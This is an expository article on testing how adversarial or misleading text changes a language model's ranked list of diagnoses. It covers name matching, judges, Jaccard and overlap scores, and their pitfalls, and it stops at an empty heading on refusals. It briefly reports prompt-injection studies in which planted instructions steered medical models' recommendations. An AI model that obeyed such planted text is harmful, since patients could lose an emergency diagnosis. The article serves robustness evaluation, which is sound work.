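# Measuring how far an adversarial input changes a language model's ranked list of diagnoses

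## Ranked diagnosis lists and how an attack on them is tested

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors shorten the list as test results come in. Large language models can also produce these lists, usually with the most likely condition first. Someone who can alter the text a model receives may also be able to change its list, for instance by removing a dangerous condition or moving a harmless one to the top. Researchers test how easily this happens by measuring how much the model's list for a case changes when the text is altered.

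The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a working diagnosis as either a list of possible conditions or a single one. Clinicians narrow a broad list as they learn more, and once only one or two candidates remain, they check whether the leading one accounts for the signs and symptoms. Until then, the list keeps several possibilities under consideration. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, cites research in which misdiagnosis was most common when physicians had never considered the correct diagnosis. Removing the correct diagnosis from the list may therefore do more harm than moving it down a place or two.

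The running example is an invented patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. A model reads the case and returns five candidates, likeliest first:

1. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lungs. It can kill within hours.
2. Acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in the blood supply to the heart muscle, which includes heart attacks. Also an emergency.
3. Pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. Usually treatable, sometimes fatal, particularly in frail patients.
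4. Pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart. Most cases settle with anti-inflammatory drugs; in a few, fluid builds up and compresses the heart.
5. Costochondritis, inflammation of the cartilage between the ribs and the breastbone. Painful but harmless.

### How a model comes to rank diagnoses

The simplest way to get a ranked list is to ask for one. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) prompted each model to give at least ten diagnoses from most to least likely. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), the output is a free-text list of ten diagnoses. A second model, whose judgements physicians had validated, looks for the correct diagnosis in the list and records its rank. Lists like these have no numerical scores, so the ranking consists only of the order in which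 the model writes the diagnoses.

A fixed output format makes ranked lists easier to compare. The models in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) return a structured record with one field for the main diagnosis and another for exactly four alternatives in order of likelihood. Every list has five places, and a program can read the rank of each diagnosis. The names are still free text, so someone has to decide whether "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" are the same entry.

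Classifiers work differently. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, adapted a model called Clef-Flash to choose among 24 diseases. It writes no text. For each disease k it computes a score z_k, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_24)]

Sorting the probabilities gives the ranked list. Names are not a problem here, but the full list always contains the same 24 diseases, so a disease can drop out only if the list is cut off, for example at the top five. The lower ranks can also depend on very small differences in probability. For one description of psoriasis, the model gave psoriasis a probability above 0.9999, which left less than 0.0001 for the other 23 diseases combined, so a tiny change might reorder them.

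Researchers can also get probabilities from a model that normally writes text. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten candidate diagnoses per case, recorded the probability that each model would write each name, and rescaled the ten probabilities to add up to 1.

### What a single answer leaves out

A cruder test that only marks the most likely diagnosis right or wrong would miss harmful changes to the rest of the list. Suppose the chest-pain patient does have a pulmonary embolism, and an alteration to the text leaves that diagnosis first but removes acute coronary syndrome from the list. The top diagnosis is still correct, but the doctor has lost a reminder to rule out a heart attack. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* makes the general point that the most probable disease may matter little to the patient's outcome,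 while missing a severe but less likely one can have grave consequences.

In Dinc and colleagues' complex cases, with all test results available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the true diagnosis as its main answer 83.3% of the time and included it somewhere in the differential 91.2% of the time. In roughly 8 cases out of 100, the right diagnosis was on the list but was not the main answer. A test that marks only the main answer right or wrong counts these cases as failures before any attack, so its score doesn't change if an attack removes the right diagnosis from the list altogether.

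A single answer can exaggerate a change as well. Feng and colleagues fed models a case one finding at a time and let them decide when to commit to a diagnosis. Putting the same early findings in a different order changed the outcome in 29.0–52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Yet at the point where the evidence had become sufficient, the probabilities over the ten candidates were nearly the same in both orders. (This was a test of ordinary reordering, with no attacker involved.)

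### The before-and-after test

The test starts with a written case, often a published case report with its ending removed. The tester gives the case to the model, which returns the clean list. The tester then alters the text and runs the same model on it, with the same instructions and settings, to get the attacked list. Comparing the two lists gives a result for that case, and the tester averages these results over many cases to score the model.

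For the chest-pain patient the two lists look like this:

| Rank | Clean list | Attacked list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | Costochondritis |
| 2 | Acute coronary syndrome | Acute coronary syndrome |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| 4 | Pericarditis | Panic attack |
| 5 | Costochondritis | Pericarditis |

Panic attack, which was not on the original list, has replaced pulmonary embolism at the top, and pulmonary embolism no longer appears at all. A panic attack is a surge of intense fear that can cause chest pain and breathlessness but is not dangerous in itself.

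In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cut each one off before the clinicians start to reason about it, and asked language models for a ranked list of three to seven diagnoses. They then presented the same case with the opinion of a clinician whose list lacked the correct diagnosis, and told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. The clinician in this condition, which they call "adversarial", is only a mistaken colleague. They ran each model on each case 20 times per condition because answers vary between runs even when the text is the same.

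Across 21 configurations of eight models, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list an average of 5.4 percentage points less often after the mistaken opinion. The drop varied widely, with 29.8 points for GPT-4o and none for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues scored whether the correct diagnosis appeared on the list separately from whether it came first. In a follow-up, the mistaken clinician began by admitting to being unsure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then included the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, compared with 67.3% without the admission and 70.5% with no clinician at all. But it still ranked that diagnosis first less often than it did with no clinician, so measuring inclusion alone would have missed the remaining harm.

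If a tester makes ten altered versions of one case and only one of another, the first case should not count ten times as much. Feng and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the versions of each case first and then over the cases. Averaging accuracy has another problem, which is that gains and losses can cancel out. If an alteration removes the correct diagnosis from the list in ten cases and adds it in ten others, accuracy stays the same although twenty lists have changed. Differences between the clean and attacked lists do not cancel out, because the difference for a case is never less than zero.

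### What testers change in the case

Only some of the input changes tested in this literature are attacks. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how well medical models hold up when their input changes. It separates misleading inputs, which put confusing or contradictory information into a believable clinical situation, from adversarial inputs, which someone designs to exploit a model's weaknesses. Misleading inputs appeared in 49% of the studies and adversarial inputs in 39%. A few studies varied the clinical context or deleted parts of the text, and some studies made more than one kind of change.

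Rewording is the mildest change. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), a non-adversarial study of diagnosis from images, rephrasing the text changed 3.3% to 27.8% of diagnoses, depending on the model and the type of image. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), also non-adversarial, covers changes in writing style, format and gender markers, but its questions concern triage, not diagnosis. Feng and colleagues tested reordering.

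*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that adding plausible but irrelevant details, while leaving the core evidence unchanged, altered Gemini's diagnosis in 40.0% of the manipulated scenarios and ChatGPT's in 30.0%. These figures are for older models, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its current size.

A misleading opinion or statement pushes a model in a particular direction. The mistaken clinician in Lopez and colleagues' study is one example. Patients can have the same effect. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients with biased beliefs lowered the accuracy of all six models tested. In *MedDialBench* (2026), simulated patients who made things up lowered accuracy by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points across five models. Patients who only withheld information lowered accuracy less.

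Planting instructions in a model's input is a true attack, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that the attacker supplies text that the model should treat as data but instead treats as an instruction. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used malicious instructions to cut the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a vaccine from 88.06% to 6.47%. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, report that the technique succeeded in 94.4% of trials, over 216 simulated conversations. Both studies looked at recommendations such as drugs, tests and vaccines. These results do not show how far prompt injection would move a list of diagnoses,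 or how often an attacker could get such text into a hospital's system.

Whatever the alteration, the comparison only makes sense if the list should have stayed the same. *MedFuzz* (2024) made this a design rule. It changes the case in ways that would leave a clinician's answer the same, then checks whether the model still gives that answer. Ahmed, by contrast, tested which symptoms the model relies on. Deleting the words about silvery scales from a description of psoriasis cut the probability of psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12% and put impetigo, a skin infection, on top. The new answer may be quite reasonable, since the telling sign is no longer there. The lying patients in *MedDialBench* raise a similar doubt, because a doctor who heard the same made-up details might also get the diagnosis wrong.

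### Any change, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack aims for any change in the list, while a targeted attack aims to raise or lower one chosen item. The type of attack affects what counts as a success, as two recent papers on models that pick from fixed options show. *S1-Evo* (2026) counts a success whenever the model is right on the original input and wrong on the altered one. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) counts a success only when the model selects the wrong option the attacker chose. If the attacker in the chest-pain case wanted panic attack in first place, the attack failed by this second definition, because costochondritis came first. It succeeded by the *S1-Evo* definition, provided that pulmonary embolism was the right answer.

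Feng and colleagues ran a well-controlled targeted test. In each of 318 cases, they picked a wrong candidate as the target and wrote two pieces of misleading evidence, one supporting it strongly and the other weakly. The two pieces matched in type and format, were about the same length, and went into the same position in the case, so any difference in the results comes from the strength of the support. The strong version raised the probability of the target and reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one.

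### Comparing the lists with each other

Most of the results so far come from checking each answer against a correct one. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) describes the limits of this approach in web search, where the usual scores are precision, the share of returned pages that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant pages that are returned. These scores rate each list separately against "ground truth", which is often unknown, and do not give a distance between two lists. The paper therefore compares the lists directly. One use is to see how a search engine's top results change when its designers add or remove a ranking rule, which is much the same experiment as the one on the chest-pain case.

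They define a top k list as k distinct items ranked 1 to k, with no ties. They do not assume that the full set of possible items is known. This suits a model writing free text, which could name almost any disease.

Medical test cases usually have a reference diagnosis, the one accepted as correct for the case, but it normally determines only one place on the list. Suppose the reference diagnosis for the chest-pain patient is acute coronary syndrome, which is second in both the clean list and the attacked list. A score based on its rank doesn't change, even though pulmonary embolism has disappeared from the attacked list. Comparing the two lists directly detects that loss, but it doesn't show which list is more accurate. If the patient turns out to have costochondritis, the attacked list is the more accurate one, yet its distance from the clean list is unchanged.

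## Deciding when two diagnosis names count as the same

Before anyone can count what an attack removed from a list, someone has to decide which names on the two lists refer to the same disease. Language models vary their wording from one answer to the next. Suppose the model had worded the chest-pain patient's attacked list like this:

| Rank | Clean list | Attacked list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | Costochondritis |
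| 2 | Acute coronary syndrome | ACS |
| 3 | Pneumonia | Community-acquired pneumonia |
| 4 | Pericarditis | Panic attack |
| 5 | Costochondritis | Acute pericarditis |

The mismatch count is the number of clean-list diagnoses missing from the attacked list. A doctor comparing these two lists would count one, the pulmonary embolism. A program that compares the names letter by letter would count four, because it finds only costochondritis on both lists. Letter-by-letter matching causes the same error in any other score computed from the two lists.

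"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the everyday and medical names for one condition, so they should count as the same diagnosis. "Anemia" and "iron deficiency anemia" are harder to judge because the second is one form of the first. *Second Opinion Matters* (Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues, 2025) merges the heart attack pair and keeps the anemia pair apart. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a non-adversarial study of how patients' phrasing affects a model's diagnoses, counts a standard subtype and its broader category as a match, which would merge both pairs. Neither rule is wrong, but they can give different mismatch counts for the same two lists.

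A clinical criterion helps with the hard cases. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from two physicians who accepted a name if it was accurate, or close enough that the patient would still get appropriate treatment safely. The two physicians agreed only 88.9% of the time, so physician ratings are an imperfect standard for an automatic matcher.

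### Exact strings and synonym dictionaries

Comparing exact strings takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it counts every rewording as a change. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), a non-adversarial study, gave Gemini 4 Carbon 400 cases in two styles of patient language. The text of the main diagnosis changed in 22 of them, so exact matching would have reported a 5.5% change rate. All 22 differed only in detail, for example by adding "(single-vessel disease)" to "coronary artery disease, stable angina".

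These false changes affect some models more than others. A model that varies its wording can look much easier to manipulate than it is when names are compared as exact strings. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether models give in to patients' beliefs about their own illness. It looks up names in a medical vocabulary first and uses a second method for names the vocabulary lacks. Comparing those leftover names as plain text would have raised the change rate of GPT-5.6 Luna by 22.2 percentage points on one set of cases and 4.5 on another. For every other model, the difference was at most 2.6 points.

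Errors can also occur before the comparison, when a program has to extract the names from free text. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) had a model extract findings, diagnoses and descriptive terms twice from each of ten texts. When labels had to match exactly, the overlap between the two extractions averaged only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because when neither extraction contained descriptive terms, the pair scored 0 on that component instead of 1.

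A synonym dictionary removes many false mismatches by converting each name to a standard form, such as "ACS" to "acute coronary syndrome". Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared the diagnoses that models gave for male and female versions of the same case, with no attacker involved, in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*. They collected every distinct name the models wrote, cleaned up the formatting, and merged names only if they were medically identical.

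A dictionary's main advantage is that a clinician can check it line by line, but it covers only the names someone has put into it. If a tester builds it from the clean lists alone, any new wording in the attacked lists will count as a mismatch, so it has to include names from both. Abbreviations also need care because "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

Checking whether names match also takes time. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, asked 22 models for five diagnoses in each of 730 cases. The 80,300 answers contained 4,905 distinct names, although the dataset covers only 49 diseases.

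### Medical vocabularies

Testers can use a published vocabulary instead of their own dictionary. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) gives each condition a code. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links the names that many vocabularies use for the same concept. Other options are SNOMED CT, a detailed terminology for health records, and Mondo, which combines several disease catalogues. Two names match if they have the same code in the chosen vocabulary.

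Assigning the codes is the hard part. Lim and colleagues use a text-similarity search to find candidate ICD-10 codes for a name, then have a language model pick the best one. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, the search alone put the right code first for 71.3%. Adding the language model raised this to 93.1%.

Comparing two lists requires the right code for both names. If errors were independent, two synonyms would both get the right code in about 87% of cases (0.931 × 0.931), or about 51% with the search alone. Lim and colleagues reduce the problem by using one table for all models, so identical names always get identical codes, but two different names for one disease can still get different codes.

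All the errors they found fell within the correct broader ICD-10 category, one level up. Comparing the broader codes would remove those errors, but it would also merge diseases that a doctor would want to keep apart. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that cutting codes to their first three characters reduced 13,172 distinct emergency diagnoses to 2,152. One category, S62, combines 210 of the original diagnoses and doesn't show which bone is broken, on which side, or whether it has moved out of place.

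Matching on the first three characters of a code can also be too strict. ICD-10 puts heart attacks under I21 and unstable angina under I20, though both are forms of acute coronary syndrome. If the clean list has "acute coronary syndrome" and the attacked list has "heart attack", checking for equal codes won't show that they are related.

One remedy is to accept related concepts as well as identical ones. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) scores models' lists against reference lists by looking up both in UMLS. It also counts a concept as a hit if it is broader or narrower than a reference concept by up to two levels. Anemia and iron deficiency anemia could then match. A tester who uses this rule treats the lost detail as unimportant, but for some diseases it will matter.

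Vocabularies also have gaps. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, UMLS was enough to settle 81–92% of the comparisons on exam-style cases for most models, but only 31–80% on cases with more specific diagnoses. Results on the more specific cases therefore depend more on the method used for the remaining comparisons.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b point the same way:

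cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two vectors pointing in the same direction score 1. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The tester picks a threshold and counts two names as the same if their similarity reaches it. These invented similarities for the chest-pain lists show how much the choice matters:

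| Clean list | Closest name on the attacked list | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Costochondritis | Costochondritis | 1.00 |
| Pericarditis | Acute pericarditis | 0.96 |
| Pneumonia | Community-acquired pneumonia | 0.90 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | ACS | 0.81 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Community-acquired pneumonia | 0.72 |

At a threshold of 0.95, three clean diagnoses have no match, so the mismatch count is 3. The count falls to 2 at 0.85 and to 1, the correct value, at 0.80. At 0.70, pulmonary embolism wrongly matches pneumonia, so the count drops to 0 and no longer reflects the attack's only real effect.

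A threshold that works for one embedding model may fail for another, since the five models that Lim and colleagues tried scored from 46.5% to 71.3% on the same coding task. Embeddings also tend to place related diseases close together, even ones with opposite treatments, such as an overactive and an underactive thyroid.

A tester can check a threshold against real pairs of diagnosis names. *The Patient Is Always Right?* measures the distance between two names, where smaller means more alike, and counts them as the same if the distance is below 0.15. In a sample of 30 pairs, every pair below the threshold was a rewording of the same diagnosis, and every real change in diagnosis was above it. This result is encouraging, but all 30 pairs came from one model on one set of cases.

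*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) instead flags the 10% of successive diagnosis pairs with the lowest similarity, those below about 0.55, as points where a conversation has gone off course. This finds the largest shifts, but it always flags 10% of the pairs in the sample, regardless of how many diagnoses actually changed.

### A language model as judge

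A language model can also compare the names directly, and it can handle abbreviations, misspellings and names that aren't in any vocabulary. But its answers depend on the instructions. Lim and colleagues object that a simple question, such as whether the predicted diagnosis is correct, leaves the criteria up to the model.

More detailed instructions differ in what they accept as a match. The prompt in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) allows a prediction to be more specific than the reference diagnosis. If this rule were used to compare two lists, a change from "anemia" to "iron deficiency anemia" would pass, while the reverse might count as a loss. Lopez and colleagues instruct their judge to require both parts of a diagnosis of the form "X due to Y" if the cause is clinically specific.

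Under the *Green Shielding* instructions, a condition and its clear cause also count as a match. A judge could therefore treat pulmonary embolism and deep vein thrombosis, the leg clot that often causes it, as the same entry. This rule may be too lenient for testing whether an attack can hide an emergency.

A judge can give more than a yes or no. The judge in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) grades each match as full, core or partial, where "core" means the main disease is right but an important detail is missing or wrong. A tester could count mismatches twice, first accepting only full matches and then accepting core matches too, to see how much the result depends on that choice. *SymptomAI* (2026) has its matcher score the ambiguity of each match from 1 to 5, so a tester could send the doubtful pairs to a clinician.

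In recent checks, judges have mostly agreed well with physicians. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the judge agreed with the physicians' consensus on every diagnosis in the sample, while individual physicians agreed with that consensus 92.67% of the time on average. In *EarlyDx*, a judge counts the matching pairs between a model's diagnoses and the recorded ones. A second judge got exactly the same count in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and a manual review of 100 cases found 94% agreement. Two judges can reach the same count by matching different pairs, so these figures may slightly overstate agreement.

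A matcher's accuracy can also be misleadingly high when most of the test pairs are different diagnoses. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained a matcher that combines the verdicts of several language models with ICD codes, embeddings and shared words. On 1,469 pairs its accuracy was 98%. Of the pairs it labeled as matches, 91% were correct, and it found 90% of the true matches. These figures imply that only about one pair in ten was a true match, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right about 90% of the time. The paper's examples of how the matcher works include a match between pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, and interstitial cystitis, a painful bladder condition.

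Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when two raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. Those studies cover many medical tasks, not only diagnosis.

A judge can have low agreement with a physician because they apply different standards. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) compared a judge with two physicians on answers to questions about health records. The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the physician who applied a strict standard and 0.572 with the lenient one. The two physicians' kappa with each other was 0.559. For diagnosis names, the strict and lenient standards would differ on pairs like the two anemias, so the tester needs to choose a standard before measuring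 how well the judge follows it.

### Giving each diagnosis only one partner

A rule that works well for comparing two diagnosis names can still miscount the differences between two lists. Suppose the clean list contains heart attack and unstable angina, and the attacked list contains acute coronary syndrome and panic attack. If a broader term counts as a match, both clean diagnoses match acute coronary syndrome. The mismatch count is then 0, even though panic attack is new and one broad term has replaced two specific ones.

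This also breaks formulas that assume ordinary sets, such as Jaccard similarity, which can give two different scores for the same two lists. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists. Counting from the clean list, two items are shared, so there are 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 distinct items and the score is 1, a perfect match. Counting from the attacked list, one item is shared, so there are 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 distinct items and the score is 1/3.

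Under a loose rule for "same", two diagnosis names can each match a third without matching each other. Heart attack and unstable angina both match acute coronary syndrome, for example, but they are different diagnoses. Requiring identical codes avoids this problem, because two names that have the same code as a third also have the same code as each other.

One-to-one matching fixes the count by allowing each name at most one partner. In the example, acute coronary syndrome can match only one of the two clean diagnoses, so the mismatch count is 1 and the Jaccard similarity is 1/3, whichever list we start from. *MedDDC-Eval* (2026) has a language model propose all the acceptable pairs, then uses an algorithm to choose the largest set of pairs in which no item appears twice. *EarlyDx* and *TrustMed-RL* also match one to one.

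Choosing the largest set of matching pairs is safer than working down the list and taking the first acceptable partner for each name. Suppose the clean list has acute coronary syndrome followed by unstable angina, and the attacked list has unstable angina followed by heart attack. Taking the first match pairs acute coronary syndrome with unstable angina. That leaves the clean list's unstable angina with only heart attack, which doesn't match it. The largest set instead pairs acute coronary syndrome with heart attack and unstable angina with unstable angina, so every name has a match. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), on skin diseases, uses a greedy procedure, which fixes pairs one at a time and can miss the largest set in this way.

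Some published formulas lack this safeguard. *Green Shielding* counts how many of a model's diagnoses match anything in a reference set. Its matching instructions, for example, count both "acute myocardial infarction" and "inferior STEMI" as heart attacks, so a model that lists both gets credit twice. Kopanichuk and colleagues add up every matching pair between two lists of k diagnoses and divide by k². Two identical lists of three unrelated diseases then score 3/9, while two lists that each give three names for the same disease score 9/9. They then divide by the experts' scores against each other, which makes the result easier to interpret but does not stop repeated names from adding to it.

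Listing one disease under two names is also a problem within a single list, because the items on a top k list have to be distinct. A tester can merge duplicates before cutting the list to k items, so that a second name for heart attack does not take the place of another disease.

### How matching errors inflate attack success

In *Green Shielding*, Li and colleagues had two clinicians review a sample of pairs of diagnosis names that two language models had judged. When the models called a pair a match, the clinicians usually agreed, especially if both models had called it one. When the models judged that a pair didn't match, the clinicians often called it a close or vague match. Most of the matching errors were missed near-equivalents.

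An older study measured the same pattern. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether the correct diagnosis appeared in each of 1,176 lists and compared its answers with physicians' judgements. GPT-4 and the physicians agreed on 82.1% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.63. GPT-4 was right for 636 of the 657 lists where it said the diagnosis was present, but wrong for 189 of the 519 where it said the diagnosis was missing.

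Those errors matter because checking whether a clean-list diagnosis survived the attack is the same task: looking for one name in a list. Suppose the clean list has k diagnoses and the attack really removed m of them. The matcher fails to recognise a fraction f of the survivors, and wrongly finds a partner for a fraction g of the ones that are gone. On average the tester will then measure

m × (1 − g) + (k − m) × f

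mismatches. In the GPT-4 data, f is 189/825, or 23%, and g is 21/351, or 6%. If an attack removes one diagnosis out of five, the tester measures 0.94 + 4 × 0.23, or about 1.9 mismatches, nearly twice the real number. If the attack removes nothing, the tester still measures about 1.1.

The effect on attack success rates can be larger. Suppose the tester counts an attack as successful if at least one diagnosis goes missing, and the attack has no effect on any list of five. If the matcher's errors are independent, this is what the tester will find:

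| Survivors the matcher fails to recognise | False mismatches per list | Apparent attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 23% | 1.15 | 73% |

Even a matcher that recognises 95% of surviving diagnoses would count an ineffective attack as successful in nearly a quarter of cases. The 23% row comes from a 2023 model and is probably too pessimistic for current judges. It also treats every name as equally hard to match, although names are easier to match when the model repeats its earlier wording.

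False matches have the opposite effect and can hide a real loss, as happened with the pulmonary embolism at the 0.70 threshold. But they were the rarer error in both clinician checks, so a clinician's time is better used checking "no match" verdicts. In the 2024 study, rereading only the 519 lists where GPT-4 found no match would have caught 189 of its 210 errors.

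## Measures that ignore order: set difference, overlap and Jaccard similarity

Once a tester has settled which names match, the simplest way to compare two lists is to ignore the ranks and look only at which diagnoses appear on each. Let A be the set of top k diagnoses on the clean list and B the set of top k on the attacked list. A ∩ B is the set of diagnoses on both lists, A ∪ B is the set on either list, and A \ B is the set on the clean list but not the attacked one. The symmetric difference, A Δ B, is the set of diagnoses on exactly one list. Vertical bars around a set denote its size.

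These sets give four common scores:

- Mismatch count: |A \ B|
- Overlap: |A ∩ B| / k
- Jaccard similarity: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
- Normalized symmetric difference: |A Δ B| / 2k

The first and last measures increase as the lists become less similar, and the other two decrease. *Consensus Answers for Queries over Probabilistic Databases* (Li and Deshpande, 2008) uses the last formula to compare top k answers to a database query. It also defines a Jaccard distance, |A Δ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity.

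In the chest-pain example, the attack removes pulmonary embolism from the top five and adds panic attack. The other four diagnoses stay on the list, so the two lists together contain six distinct diagnoses. In the top three, costochondritis replaces pulmonary embolism.

| | Top 5 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared diagnoses | 4 | 2 |
| Distinct diagnoses | 6 | 4 |
| Mismatch count | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap | 0.80 | 0.67 |
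| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Normalized symmetric difference | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The attack removed the model's leading diagnosis, a condition that can kill within hours, but the overlap of 0.80 alone could suggest that little changed. Every score in the top 5 column would be the same if the attack had instead replaced one harmless condition (costochondritis) with another (panic attack).

### Converting one score into another

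When both lists have k items, the mismatch count determines the other three scores. Suppose m of the clean diagnoses are missing from the attacked list. Then k − m diagnoses are on both lists. The attacked list also has k places, so it must contain m new diagnoses, and the two lists together have k + m distinct ones. Fagin and colleagues use the same counts, written in terms of the number of shared items. Putting them into the definitions gives:

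Overlap = (k − m) / k

Jaccard similarity = (k − m) / (k + m)

Normalized symmetric difference = 2m / 2k = m / k

For a single pair of lists, then, the four scores carry the same information, so reporting several of them gives no more evidence of an effect than reporting one.

In *When Stability Fails*, a non-adversarial study, Riasat (2026) had language models pick 20 genes from a table of results and compared each model's picks under two wordings of the request. One model's lists had an overlap of 0.85 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.74, while another's had 0.15 and 0.08. An overlap of 0.85 means the lists shared 17 of 20 genes, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 17/23, or 0.74, and sharing 3 genes gives 3/37, or 0.08.

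For lists of five, only six results are possible:

| Mismatches | Overlap | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When an adversarial input replaces diagnoses in a list of five, overlap falls by the same amount for each one lost, while Jaccard similarity falls by 0.33 for the first and only 0.11 for the last. A Jaccard similarity of 0.67 can therefore seem worse than it is, since it means only one of the five diagnoses was replaced, the smallest possible change in membership.

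The two scores are easy to mix up. Tsintsiper and colleagues compared lists of exactly five diagnoses for male and female versions of the same case. They explain Jaccard similarity with an example in which the lists share four diagnoses out of five distinct ones, for a score of 4/5, or 0.80. But two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six distinct ones, so the score should be 4/6, or 0.67. The averages they report are all low enough to fit the correct formula, so the error may be only in the example.

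For lists of equal length, the mismatch count also behaves like an ordinary distance. It is the same in both directions, and the count between the first and last lists is never more than the sum of the counts at each step. If one alteration removes one diagnosis and a second removes two, the final list lacks at most three of the original diagnoses, because each missing diagnosis was removed at one of the two steps.

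A tester who runs the same case several times may want one list to represent all the runs. Li and Deshpande prove that the set of k diagnoses with the smallest average symmetric difference from the runs' top-k lists consists of the k diagnoses that appear in those lists most often. Tsintsiper and colleagues instead ran each version of a case ten times, ranked the diagnoses by their median position, and kept the top five.

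### When the lists have different lengths

The conversions above fail if one list is longer than the other, which can easily happen. Lopez and colleagues, for example, let models give three to seven diagnoses. A list can also be shorter because the tester merged two names for the same disease.

Suppose the clean list has five diagnoses. One attack makes the model stop after three of them, and another keeps all five and adds five new ones.

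| | Three of the five remain | All five remain, five added |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses lost | 2 | 0 |
| Diagnoses added | 0 | 5 |
| Jaccard similarity | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| (k − m) / (k + m), with k = 5 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

The shortcut formula gives the wrong Jaccard similarity in both columns. It assumes that every lost diagnosis makes room for exactly one new one.

The mismatch count includes only lost diagnoses, so the second attack scores 0 even though the doctor now has twice as many possibilities to consider. Swapping the two lists would give a count of 5. Cutting both lists to the top five makes them equal in length, but the count then depends on where the new diagnoses appear. If they take the first five places, all the original diagnoses are cut and the count is 5.

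Some researchers use the overlap coefficient to compare lists of unequal length. It divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list, so it equals 1 whenever one list contains all of the other, and both attacks in the table would score 1.00.

In one task from Riasat's gene study, 35 genes in the table met the stated condition. One model's answer had an overlap coefficient of 1.00 with the correct set but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.28, which Riasat attributes to over-selection. If the answer included all 35 correct genes, a score of 0.28 means that the model returned about 125 genes. The overlap coefficient alone would not have shown any error.

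A tester can avoid most of these problems by asking the model for a fixed number of diagnoses. Where that isn't possible, reporting the lost and added diagnoses separately is clearer than combining them in one score, because omitting an emergency diagnosis and padding the list are different kinds of harm.

### Refusals and empty lists

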